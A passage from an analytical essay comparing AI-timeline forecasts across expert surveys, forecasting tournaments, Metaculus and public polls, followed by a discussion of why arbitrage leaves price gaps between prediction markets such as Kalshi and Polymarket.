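Only respondents asked about HLMI were told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the FAOL answers should be lower in proportion to the chance that a disaster stops research first. The average chance of HLMI within ten years was 18.3%, and of FAOL 6.0%. For the instruction alone to produce that difference, respondents would need to have thought that a disaster had about a two-thirds chance of derailing science within a decade (1 − 6.0/18.3 = 0.67). The figures for 20 years, 34.7% and 12.3%, imply almost the same chance. The calculation is rough because it assumes that people who expect disasters have typical views about AI, but the implied risk is so high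 that the instruction can't explain much of the gap.

Respondents may have thought of occupations as including physical work and of tasks as purely mental. Grace and colleagues raise this possibility based on testing the questions with people who thought aloud as they answered. But the answers about individual occupations suggest that this doesn't fully explain why occupations got later dates than tasks. Respondents expected AI researchers, who work at desks, to be automated later than any of the 39 specific tasks in the survey. The latest of those tasks, solving a famous open problem in mathematics, was forecast at 27 years, compared with 24 for HLMI. Respondents therefore expected a desk job to be automated after HLMI, which should include everything the job involves.

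Respondents may have read "task" narrowly, as something short and well specified, and thought of a job as also requiring a person to decide what needs doing, deal with colleagues and take responsibility for the outcome. This reading fits the result for AI researchers. But the organisers meant "task" to cover work of any size, so if respondents read it narrowly, the 2047 date is a forecast of something weaker than HLMI as the organisers defined it. That would also shrink the LEAP puzzle, because the milestone ESPAI's respondents had in mind might be no harder than LEAP's AGI.

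The two groups answered different questions before the main one. FAOL respondents first gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and dated that before dating FAOL, which can't logically come before the last occupation. HLMI respondents had instead considered four of the 39 tasks, and the survey's forecasts put all but six of the 39 within ten years. FAOL respondents therefore came to the main question with a late date in mind, while HLMI respondents had mostly early dates in mind.

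Each respondent saw a random selection of tasks, so if the examples matter, those who got difficult ones should have given later dates for HLMI. Anyone could check this in the anonymised answers that AI Impacts has published. A better experiment would be to ask the same people both questions, in random order, and see whether the gap remains.

Respondents mostly seem to have been thinking of jobs they considered difficult, including their own. The most common category they named was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by science with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. These answers seem to count against the suggestion by 80,000 Hours that respondents were thinking of jobs like the priesthood, where customers would insist on a human.

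The phrase "full automation of labor" suggests a world where machines have taken over the jobs. Grace and colleagues think some respondents may have answered about that world, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. The published answers aren't enough to confirm this or rule it out.

Many respondents may not have thought their forecasts through. A person with a settled forecast would give matching answers in the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities forms, so the doubling from 17 to 34 years suggests that many respondents don't have one. Adamczewski remarks that purists might call expert opinion on these dates "undefined or unstable" instead of saying that experts disagree. However, carelessness alone would make answers noisier and wouldn't push FAOL later in every survey. It more plausibly explains why the wording and the earlier examples had so much influence.

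The narrow reading of "task" and the effect of the examples look like the best explanations for the gap, and they probably reinforce each other. Neither is a reason to prefer 2047 or 2116. Adamczewski treats the two questions as forms of one question and pools the answers, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Neither group gave the pooled 50% date, but it takes both sets of answers into account. Most readers see only the HLMI date. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found that six reported only the HLMI date, one reported both dates and 13 reported neither.

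AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the results of the December 2024 survey as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Different wording is unlikely to explain the earlier dates because, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the questions stay almost identical from one survey to the next. The organisers have also kept all the alternative forms since finding that answers are sensitive to them. Forecasts from different forms can still disagree widely after they move earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, the HLMI date fell by 13 years and the FAOL date by 48, but they were still 69 years apart.

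### Percentages and "1 in X"

The form of a question can matter far more when the event is unlikely. Alongside its 2022 forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate the chance that humanity goes extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5%, between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1%) and experts (6%).

In a follow-up, the institute gave members of the same sample examples of low-probability events, such as being struck by lightning, and asked for the chance in the form "1 in X". The median fell from 5%, or 1 in 20, to about 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. In log-odds, that is a bigger change than going from 99% to 1%.

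The experiment changed both the examples and the format, so it can't show how much each contributed. Both could matter. On a percentage scale, people tend to write whole numbers, and the smallest above zero is 1%. A person who means "almost certainly not" may well write 1% or 5%, whereas the "1 in X" format makes it easy to give a much smaller probability. The examples also suggest what sort of X is normal, and comparing extinction with a lightning strike gets people thinking in very small numbers. Neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million is a reliable measure of what the public believes.

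Experts' answers may not change as much with the form of the question. In a comment under the post *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, an employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee thought it had probably affected the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but it is a guess.

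The same worry applies to ESPAI, whose respondents gave a median 5% chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. AI Impacts acknowledges the concern that researchers who write 5% may mean something more like 0.01%, or even less. It also points out that four differently worded questions about this risk got similar medians in 2023, with three at 5% and one at 10%. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one phrase, but weaker evidence about the number itself, because the agreement doesn't show what the same researchers would have answered if asked for a chance of "1 in X".

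### Limited choices

Some surveys restrict answers to a list of options, and the effect of this is hard to measure without randomly splitting respondents between formats. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, which used one of ESPAI's extinction questions but offered ranges instead of a blank box. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, against 5% among ESPAI's researchers. The ranges may have contributed to this gap of roughly 45 points, but the audience had also chosen to attend an event on the subject, the question had an extra word about AI being "unimpeded", and more than two years had passed between the surveys. These results can't show how much each difference contributed.

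LEAP's scenario question had only three options, and the slowest was already ambitious. A commenter on titotal's *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey* argued that panelists might have forecast less progress than the slow scenario describes if the institute had asked differently. Metaculus forecasters did not expect household robots that do various chores until mid-2032, later than in the slow scenario. People often take the range of options as a hint about what is reasonable, so a set that starts high can raise their answers. A co-author of the LEAP report replied that the team had tried versions with a description of current AI, but that a longer survey introduces other errors, and that LEAP includes tests of question form, with results to follow.

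### Whether any form is more accurate

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, lists framing effects among the main limitations of expert surveys but does not settle which form of question to trust. Grace and colleagues, who organise ESPAI, write that they do not know whether the fixed-years or the fixed-probabilities form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight.

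"More accurate" could mean that a question form better brings out what respondents believe, or that its answers turn out to be closer to what happens. ESPAI's 39 tasks could provide evidence on the second meaning, because the random split covered them too and many had forecast dates within a few years. Researchers can score each half's answers as tasks are completed.

If Todd is right that nearly all forecasters expected recent milestones later than they happened, the fixed-probabilities form will probably score better simply because it produces earlier dates. Even a form that made everyone's answers too early would score better during a period of surprisingly fast progress, and it would score worse during a slow one. A fair comparison needs milestones from several periods, including some that arrived later than expected.

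For very small probabilities, the natural test is to ask in both forms about rare events whose frequency is known, such as deaths from particular accidents, and see which answers are closer to the known figures. This would show whether people who write 5% can mean one in a million, though it wouldn't prove that the better form also works for extinction, which has no track record. In the discussion of the tournament, the institute's employee said that forecasting low probabilities had been studied very little and that a project to change this was under way.

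## Who answers, and when

When several groups answer the same question, the gap between their forecasts comes from who is answering, not from the wording. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would reach 80% success on eight-hour software tasks. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public.

The groups agreed much more closely about the months just ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Superforecasters said 3.5 hours, experts 3.4 and the public 3, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The public's medians imply that the length will double in about eight months, then take until 2037 to grow from 3 hours to 8, which is less than one and a half further doublings. The superforecasters' medians also imply a slowdown, from about seven months per doubling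 to about twenty. So the nine-year gap between the public and superforecasters comes almost entirely from different beliefs about how long the recent pace will last. The medians come from two separate questions, though, so individual panelists may not hold exactly these views. Three days before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's figure for December.

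Anthropic's staff and the American public are much further apart. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the two groups' answers from August 2026. It found that 39% of US adults and 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff, but only 5% of US workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then. But according to Park's Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the two groups gave similar accounts of what AI could do at the time of the survey. As in LEAP, they disagreed mostly about the future.

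The organisers of the two surveys found their respondents in very different ways:

| Group | How the organisers found them | Number | Weighted to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | Invitations to highly cited computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers, plus people they recommended | 339 | The invitation list |
| LEAP superforecasters | A list kept by the forecasting company Good Judgment | 60 | Nothing |
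| LEAP public | Mostly people who had stuck with the institute's earlier, longer studies | 1,400 | US population |
| US adults (Anthropic survey) | An online panel that people sign up for, run by the pollster Morning Consult | 10,980 | US population |
| Anthropic staff | An internal poll of all departments | 1,334 | Nothing |

The LEAP counts, from Murphy and colleagues, cover its first three surveys in 2025. LEAP's public participants are not typical of the public, since they had already shown unusual patience with long questionnaires. Carelessness probably doesn't explain their late dates, since neither those who had been accurate in earlier studies nor those who had been inaccurate consistently expected more progress than the other group.

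In the Anthropic survey, adults could answer "don't know", and 12% to 21% did, depending on the question. The analysis excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. This difference can't explain the gap on Nobel-level discoveries. Even if 21% of adults chose "don't know" on that question, and all of them would otherwise have said yes, the adults' figure would rise only to 52%.

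### Why groups differ

Metaculus lets anyone forecast, so its crowd consists of people who chose to spend time on the question, and 80,000 Hours suspects that they are unusually interested in AI. Two groups of forecasters with excellent records on current events give some idea of how much this could matter. In January 2023 Samotsvety, a small team that had studied AI closely, gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030 and 63% by 2050. Three months earlier, superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had given 1% and 20.5%, as Hadshar reports in a post written with the institute. Interest in AI can't explain the whole gap, because Samotsvety was forecasting a machine that could pass a demanding Turing test, while the tournament asked whether Bostrom would say AGI existed, and ChatGPT was released between the two forecasts.

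People who expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to apply to companies that expect the same. Employees who own shares may have a further reason to expect rapid progress, because they gain if AI advances quickly. Anthropic, for example, was a public company worth $1 trillion by late November 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). 80,000 Hours makes a similar point about the leaders of AI companies, who want to raise funding, but adds that they see the next generation of systems before anyone else does and have been among the most accurate about recent progress.

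Hiring probably explains the staff poll better than incentives do, because an employee answering an internal survey has little to gain by exaggerating. If working in AI made people expect faster progress, LEAP's industry experts should stand out, but Murphy and colleagues found only small and rarely statistically significant differences between its experts in industry, computer science, economics and policy. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked for one of the five leading companies, so LEAP might easily miss an effect that exists only inside those companies.

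Daily use of the best models might change expectations too. Among US adults who use AI at work, 26% told Sacher and colleagues that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. In both groups, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, and the link is about equally strong. Sacher and colleagues think the groups have had different experiences of AI but have similar theories of the job market. That is plausible, but the people with the most experience also chose to work at Anthropic, so the survey can't separate the effects of experience and hiring. Anthropic could test this by polling new recruits before their first day and again a year later.

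Surveys also differ in whether they pay for accuracy. LEAP awards prizes using a scoring rule under which people do best, on average, by reporting what they really believe. ESPAI did not reward accuracy. The prizes should make LEAP's answers more careful, at least for questions that resolve soon, because a prize for being right about 2050 is a weak incentive.

Finally, every survey misses the people who decline to answer, and they may think differently from those who accept. Even a good survey can miss most of the people it tries to reach. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses. In an August 2024 survey, 91% of the panelists it approached responded, but the response rate was 3% counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had since dropped out.

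Pollsters can partly correct for this in surveys of the general public, because they know the population's age, education and so on and can give more weight to underrepresented groups. Nobody has equivalent data on AI experts, which is why the Pew Research Center left its survey of them unweighted. LEAP's organisers used their invitation list as a substitute. Of the 1,640 people in industry on the list, 57 (about 3.5%) completed a survey, compared with 96 of the 881 people in policy (about 11%). Staff of the top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents. People with ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose members often work on the risks of AI, made up 14% of invitees and 28% of respondents.

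Weighting LEAP's answers to match the list hardly changed the results. Weighting can have little effect even when groups disagree substantially. If panelists with ties to Effective Altruism gave an event a 40% chance and all the others gave it 20%, the average would be 25.6% with the first group at 28% of the panel and 22.8% with it at 14%. However, the weights can't correct for characteristics that the organisers didn't record, such as willingness to fill in a 44-minute survey every month.

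### The 2022 Persuasion Tournament

Groups might disagree because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute's Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months to exchange arguments and forecast catastrophes and related developments, including several in AI. The tournament had four stages of forecasting and discussion, and teams wrote up their members' main arguments. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so participants had a reason to argue well and to listen. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022.

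Superforecasters and experts disagreed on most questions, and more about AI than about anything else. These were their final medians:

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms by 2030 that AGI exists | 1% | 3% |
| Bostrom affirms by 2050 that AGI exists | 20.5% | 45.5% |
| Bostrom affirms by 2100 that AGI exists | 74.8% | 85% |
| World output exceeds its previous record by more than 15% in some year before 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |
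| Date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |

"Advanced AI" meant a single system that passes four tests. They resemble Metaculus' tests for general AI, but one uses the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* instead of the model car.

After four months of debate, the two groups were still 14 years apart on advanced AI. The table gives only final forecasts, so it doesn't show how much the debate narrowed the gap. The groups had still not converged in a follow-up survey between November 2022 and February 2023, when superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 and experts gave 25%. That survey defined AGI differently, roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour.

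One team thought its members differed mainly in which part of history they were extrapolating from. Those who forecast early dates extended the progress of the previous year or two. Those who forecast late dates extrapolated from about 75 years of AI research, in which many optimistic predictions had failed.

The long view can be made precise with a rule that Laplace devised for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If n years have passed without the event, and a forecaster knows nothing else, the chance that it happens within the next m years is

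m / (n + m + 1)

Laplace's rule of succession, applied to 75 years without AGI by 2022, gives a chance of 28 / 104, or about 27%, that AGI arrives by 2050. The chance doesn't reach 50% until 2098. A forecaster who extends a trend of rapid improvement gets a far earlier date. The rule ignores everything that has changed about AI since the 1950s, while the trend may be too short to trust. Both sides accept the same facts, so more debate doesn't easily settle which method is better.

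In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. But Epoch AI points out that two people could expect the same scores and still disagree about when HLMI will arrive, because one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards it. It gives this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

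The expert figures from the tournament are also shakier than they look. Only 12 to 15 experts answered the questions about Bostrom, and no more than 24 gave a date for advanced AI. The follow-up survey shows how much this can matter, because it repeated the question about world output and far more people answered:

| | In the tournament | In the follow-up survey |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
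| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| Specialists in the subject | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The tournament column covers only people who also took the follow-up survey, so the experts' figure is slightly lower than the 19% given above. The gap between superforecasters and experts was 14 points when 10 experts answered and 7 points when 58 did. The follow-up had no prizes or teamwork, which might have changed people's answers, but the superforecasters took it under the same conditions and their answers barely changed. The more likely explanation is that the few experts who answered during the tournament were more impressed by AI than their colleagues were.

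Superforecasters do not always expect AI later than experts do, although they did in the tournament. In LEAP's first three surveys, in 2025, they expected slightly less progress than the experts. By the spring of 2026 they gave earlier median dates than the experts for both AGI and the eight-hour software tasks. The experts and questions were different, so the reversal may not reflect a change of mind. Part of the reason may be that several years of measurements exist for the software question. A forecaster who prefers to start from the historical record will then start from the trend, so the two habits that divided the teams in 2022 lead to similar dates.

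### How forecasts age

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, a month after the tournament closed, so the tournament's dates came from people who had never used it. Some of the superforecasters' other predictions, about the growth of computing power used to train AI, had already proved wrong when 80,000 Hours reviewed them.

The Metaculus forecast for general AI shows how far a date can move:

| When | Median date | Years away |
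|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 2070 | 50 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2040 | 17 |
| Early 2025 | Mid-2030 | 5 |
| February 2026 | 2033 | 7 |
| After 10 November 2026 | April 2030 | 3.4 |

About 30 years of the 40-year drop in the forecast came before ChatGPT was released. Tournament teams at the time attributed that drop to models such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2. The forecast has also moved later at times, so an old Metaculus date can be too early or too late.

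Metaculus' crowd changes as people join and leave, so its median can move even if nobody changes their mind. LEAP's repeated question about AI's impact by 2040 avoids this problem. Over nine months, the average ratings of experts and superforecasters rose slightly, and the public's rose by only 0.07 of a level. About 15% of participants raised their rating by more than one level and 11% lowered theirs by more than one, so much of the movement cancelled out in the averages. The share of experts who thought level 8, the level of electricity, was the likeliest outcome rose more clearly, from 38% to 53%.

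If HLMI doesn't arrive, a forecast's median date moves later over time, even if nobody learns anything else about AI. ESPAI's 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the remaining 90% has to be scaled up to 100%, so the chance by 2047 becomes 40 / 90, or 44%, and the median moves a few years later. If the median date instead stays the same from one survey to the next, respondents expect slightly faster progress than the earlier forecast implied. The shift to earlier dates in recent surveys is therefore a bigger change than it appears.

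Some survey results are already old when they are published. AI Impacts collected ESPAI's latest answers in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. Sacher and colleagues were quicker, publishing in mid-October 2026 on answers from August. But Park notes that Morning Consult had put the same questions to 7,613 adults in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. That was the largest change on any question. The median respondent's answers implied economic growth of 5.6% for 2030, compared with 5.4% in August. The second sample contained different people, so some of the five-point rise may come from the change in sample.

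Specialists' forecasts can become outdated just as fast. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues said that their timelines had become only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident in them after improving their model and evidence. By November they had moved their dates much earlier.

### Comparing sources at one date

The result of adjusting an old survey to the present depends heavily on the method. LEAP's median for AGI was 2050 in the spring of 2026. Between June and November, Metaculus' median for general AI moved from February 2033 to April 2030. If LEAP's experts had moved by the same number of years, their date would now be 2047. If their time remaining had instead fallen by about half, as it did on Metaculus, halving their 24 years would give 2039. If they hadn't moved, the date would still be 2050. LEAP's experts and Metaculus' crowd don't always move together, so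 there is no good reason to choose any one of these dates.

It is simpler to compare the older survey with Metaculus' forecast from when the survey was in the field. Metaculus updates its forecast continuously and keeps the history, so a reader can look this up. The comparison is then between people who had seen the same news. The table shows the gap measured this way for four forecasts, alongside the gap from Metaculus' most recent forecast, April 2030.

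| Forecast | Median | Metaculus at about the same time | Gap then | Gap from the latest Metaculus date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, advanced AI (October 2022) | 2060 | 2040 | 20 years | 30 years |
| Tournament experts, advanced AI (October 2022) | 2046 | 2040 | 6 years | 16 years |
| LEAP experts, AGI (April–May 2026) | 2050 | 2033 | 17 years | 20 years |
| LEAP superforecasters, AGI (April–May 2026) | 2047 | 2033 | 14 years | 17 years |

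Timing explains ten of the 16 years' difference for the tournament's experts, but only three of the 20 or 17 years for LEAP. The rest reflects differences in respondents and definitions. Metaculus' question includes a robotics test that the other two leave out, which ought to make its date the latest of the three. LEAP's dates assume that most of the panel will eventually agree that AGI exists.

Any two sources can be matched by date as long as one has a continuous record. The relevant date is always when people answered, not when the results came out. ESPAI's latest answers should therefore be compared with the Metaculus forecast from December 2024, when forecasters there expected general AI in about five years.

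## Why trading does not close the gaps

When two venues sell the same contract at different prices, a trader can buy YES where it is cheaper and NO on the other venue. Exactly one of the two shares will pay $1, so if the pair costs less than $1, the trader profits whatever happens. This trade, called arbitrage, pushes up the low prices and should in theory close the gap. In practice, gaps between venues can last for months. For distant events, the simplest reason is that the trader has to wait until the contract resolves to collect the $1.

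Suppose YES costs 20 cents on one venue, NO on the same event costs 74 cents on another, and fees come to 1 cent. A trader who buys both pays 95 cents for a sure dollar, a return of 5.3%. That is about 56% a year if the event is six weeks away, but about 1.3% a year if it is four years away. Someone who can earn 4% a year on government bonds would not make the four-year trade, even though it involves no risk.

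### The band in which nobody gains by trading

The same arithmetic applies to a trader who uses only one venue. Let q be the trader's probability for the event, r the yearly interest rate available elsewhere and T the number of years until the contract pays. A dollar due in T years is worth 1/(1 + r)^T today, so a YES share is worth q/(1 + r)^T to this trader and a NO share is worth (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T. Buying YES at price P makes sense only if

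P < q / (1 + r)^T

A NO share costs 1 − P, so buying NO makes sense only if 1 − P is less than (1 − q)/(1 + r)^T, which is the same as

P > 1 − (1 − q) / (1 + r)^T

At any price between these two limits, the trader gains nothing by opening a position on either side. With q at 20%, r at 4% and T at four years, the band runs from about 17 to 32 cents. The formula leaves out fees and assumes the trader doesn't mind risk. It applies only to new positions, because someone who already owns shares may still want to sell them.

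This table shows the band for a trader who believes the chance is 20% and could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The last column is for a venue that pays 3.5% a year on positions.

| Time until payout | Band with no interest | Width | Band with 3.5% interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 19.9 to 20.3 cents | 0.3 cents | 20 cents |
| One year | 19.2 to 23.1 cents | 3.8 cents | 19.9 to 20.4 cents |
| Four years | 17.1 to 31.6 cents | 14.5 cents | 19.6 to 21.5 cents |
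| Ten years | 13.5 to 46.0 cents | 32.4 cents | 19.1 to 23.8 cents |

The width is 1 − 1/(1 + r)^T regardless of what the trader believes. Before fees, it is also the largest price gap between two venues that arbitrage will leave open. A pair of shares that costs 85.5 cents and pays $1 in four years returns 4% a year, so a trader who can earn 4% elsewhere has no reason to close a gap smaller than 14.5 cents.

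For an unlikely event, most of the band lies above the trader's belief. Correcting a price that is too high means buying NO at 70 or 80 cents a share, while correcting one that is too low means buying YES at only about 20 cents, and the money is tied up for the same four years. Distant contracts on unlikely events can therefore stay overpriced more easily than underpriced.

In an extreme example, Polymarket sold contracts through much of 2025 on whether Jesus Christ would return that year, and for months NO cost about 96 cents. A trader who was certain of NO and could earn 4% elsewhere would have had no reason to pay more than that for a dollar paid a year later. So the price could imply a 4% chance of the Second Coming even if every trader was certain it would not happen.

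Gebele and Matthes (2026) used this contract to introduce *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, their study of how much traders charge for waiting. They took Polymarket contracts that ran for at least two weeks and on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, and they dropped those that later reversed sharply. For each length of time left until payout, they treated the highest prices as belonging to outcomes that traders considered certain, so the gap between those prices and a dollar was the charge for waiting. The charge averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on the cutoff for "highest".

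They then tested whether this charge explains the known tendency of market prices to understate near-certain outcomes by more when settlement is further away. Correcting the prices for the charge removed between 48% and 88% of that pattern. The estimates are probably a little high, because a price of 97 cents may reflect some real doubt as well as the cost of waiting. Even so, the estimates suggest that 4% is a reasonable figure for r. At 3% the four-year band would be 11 cents wide, and at 7% it would be 24 cents.

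### What changes when a venue pays interest

If a venue pays interest on money tied up in positions, waiting costs a trader only the difference between that rate and what the money could earn elsewhere. This is why the bands in the last column are so much narrower.

Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on both cash and open positions to eligible users in the United States and its territories who keep an average balance of at least $250. The rate can change at any time, and was 4.05% when Kalshi announced the scheme in *Great deal. Bad graphic design*. Polymarket pays 4.00%, but only on 13 listed events, none of them about AI. They cover elections, the fates of five national leaders and a ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine. Polymarket has said it will replace the scheme with a new reward system.

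So a trader who arbitrages an AI contract between the two venues earns interest only on the Kalshi share. In the 95-cent example, if prices stay about where they are until the event and the 20-cent YES is on Kalshi, the interest raises the four-year return from 1.3% a year to about 2.0%. If the 74-cent NO is on Kalshi instead, the return is about 3.9% a year, which is nearly enough to justify the trade. The trader buys NO on Kalshi when YES is too expensive there, so arbitrage should correct an excessive price sooner on Kalshi than on Polymarket. YES shares on distant, unlikely events should therefore tend to cost more on Polymarket.

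Gebele and Matthes found some support for this. Kalshi's near-certain contracts traded closer to a dollar than Polymarket's for most lengths of time before payout. The two also differ in their users, fees and contracts, so interest may not fully explain the difference.

Whether traders earn interest on their positions also affects how precisely a price reflects their beliefs. In April 2026, Kalshi's contract on OpenAI announcing AGI before 2030 cost 44 cents, with about 3.7 years to run. For a trader who could earn 4% elsewhere and earns nothing on the position, that price is consistent with any belief from about 35% to 51%. If the trader collects Kalshi's 3.5% interest, the range narrows to 43% to 45%. So the price is a fairly precise forecast if it is set by Americans whose balances qualify for interest, but a vague one if it is set by other people.

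### Gaps between venues

No two exchanges share a list of events, so researchers have to match contracts before they can measure how often venues disagree. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) looked for matches among 102,275 events on ten venues, including Kalshi, Polymarket and PredictIt, from 2018 to August 2025. They left out sports, as well as Metaculus and Manifold, because nobody risks real money on those two sites.

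Comparing every event with every other would have meant billions of pairs, so they narrowed the field in steps:

1. They kept only pairs from different venues, in the same subject category and open at overlapping times.
2. They turned each contract's text into a list of numbers that captures its meaning, and kept the 20 closest matches for each contract.
3. A language model discarded the clearly incompatible pairs. It then compared the rules of the rest, including deadlines and sources, to judge whether two contracts would always resolve the same way or whether a YES on one would guarantee a YES on the other.

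A person checked 1,000 of the pairs that reached the last step and agreed with the model almost every time. The researchers estimate that the rate of false matches is below 2%.

About 6% of events had a related contract on another venue, and a few appeared on as many as eight venues. Events listed on more than one venue tended to run for weeks, while the median event lasted just over a day. About 8% of Polymarket's markets had an exact equivalent elsewhere, compared with about 2% of Kalshi's, mainly because Kalshi lists many more events.

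The researchers had good enough data to compare prices on seven of the ten venues. Among the 1,000 most heavily traded combinations, the typical gap was 2–4% after subtracting estimated fees and the spread between buying and selling prices. Heavier trading made the gaps smaller but didn't remove them. Some equivalent pairs offered a profitable arbitrage for almost the whole time that both contracts were open. The rest almost never did, usually because a venue's fees were larger than the gap.

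Gebele and Matthes attribute the gaps largely to traders being unable to cancel a YES on one venue against a NO on another, so they have to hold both until the end. This can't fully explain gaps between contracts that last a few weeks. At 4% annual interest, waiting six weeks costs about half a cent per dollar, while a 3% gap is a return of around 30% a year. Traders who pass that up must have other reasons, such as doubts about the rules, limits on how much they can invest, or having no account on one of the venues. For AI contracts that run for several years, the wait alone is enough to explain the gaps.

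The 2024 US presidential election was the most heavily traded event in the data, with $3.3 billion changing hands on Polymarket and more than $1 billion on Kalshi. Neither venue charged fees on it. Before election night, the price of YES on Donald Trump differed between them by about 3 cents on average, and by up to 7 cents for sustained periods. Polymarket settled when the television networks called the race, while Kalshi settled at the inauguration, 11 weeks later. A trader who bought YES on Polymarket and NO on Kalshi would win at least one side unless the networks declared Trump the loser and he took office anyway. The yearly return on the trade ranged from single digits to several hundred percent, depending on when the money came back.

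Differing beliefs could explain these gaps, though Gebele and Matthes consider this implausible because everyone had the same news. Kalshi served mostly Americans, and Polymarket mostly people elsewhere. These two groups could read the same polls and disagree, and if few people could trade on both venues, each price would reflect the beliefs of its own traders. The barrier between the venues would then keep the gap open without necessarily having caused it.

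The study also simulates a simple strategy. From 2022 on, a trader always enters the highest-yielding arbitrage between equivalent contracts, holds it until both settle, and then picks the next. After fees and spreads, the return was 1,219% over 800 days. That figure needs a good deal of caution:

- It comes from only 15 trades, which works out at an average gain of about 19% each, so a few unusual gaps could account for most of it.
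- The strategy selects the most extreme prices, and these are where a false match is likeliest to turn up. Two contracts with subtly different rules will look like a wonderful arbitrage until they settle differently.
- It assumes that the trader can legally hold positions on every venue.
- A percentage return doesn't show how much money the gap could absorb. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes people who spend hours finding a mispriced market and can then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects.

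### Arbitrage within one venue

Arbitrage is easier on a single venue, where the trader needs only one account and one set of rules covers all the shares. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket in the year to April 2025. The most successful account made $2 million from about 4,000 transactions.

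Traders made almost all their profits from prices that didn't add up within a single event. They made about $10.6 million when the YES and NO prices for one outcome added up to more or less than $1, and another $29 million when the prices for all the possible outcomes, such as the candidates in an election, didn't add up correctly. Arbitrage between separate but logically linked markets brought in only about $95,000, a quarter of one percent of the total.

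Linked markets were also hard to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare about 46,000 pairs of markets on the 2024 US elections, and it judged 1,576 to be linked. A separate program found the kind of link needed for arbitrage in 374 of these, but when the researchers read those pairs, they confirmed only 13. So traders enforce relations they can check by adding up prices, but seldom enforce those that require reading two sets of rules, as most relations between AI milestones do.

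The researchers compared only markets with the same end date, so these totals would exclude any arbitrage between, say, a market on AGI being announced before 2027 and one on it being announced before 2028. They also treated purchases up to about an hour apart as a single arbitrage, so some of the $40 million may have gone to traders who bought one side, watched the price move and then bought the other, which carries risk.

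Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, isolated the effect of having to wait. They used a feature of Polymarket's markets with several outcomes. If exactly one of A, B and C will happen, then NO on A plus NO on B pays the same as $1 plus YES on C:

| Outcome | NO on A + NO on B | $1 + YES on C |
|---|---|---|
| A happens | 0 + 1 = $1 | 1 + 0 = $1 |
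| B happens | 1 + 0 = $1 | 1 + 0 = $1 |
| C happens | 1 + 1 = $2 | 1 + 1 = $2 |

Polymarket lets traders swap the first bundle for the second immediately, which gives them their dollar back before the event. It doesn't offer the reverse swap, so the profit from the opposite mispricing is just as certain but comes only after the event.

Of the $1.12 million in arbitrage profits that Gebele and colleagues identified up to the end of 2025, $1.086 million came through the swap and only $32,000 from traders who bought a complete set of shares and waited for the result. In order books from April and May 2026, mispricing was also much rarer on the side where the swap works, and it seemed to disappear faster. The $1.12 million total is far below Saguillo and colleagues' $40 million, probably in part because Gebele and colleagues were much stricter about timing and counted only shares bought within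 about ten seconds of a swap.

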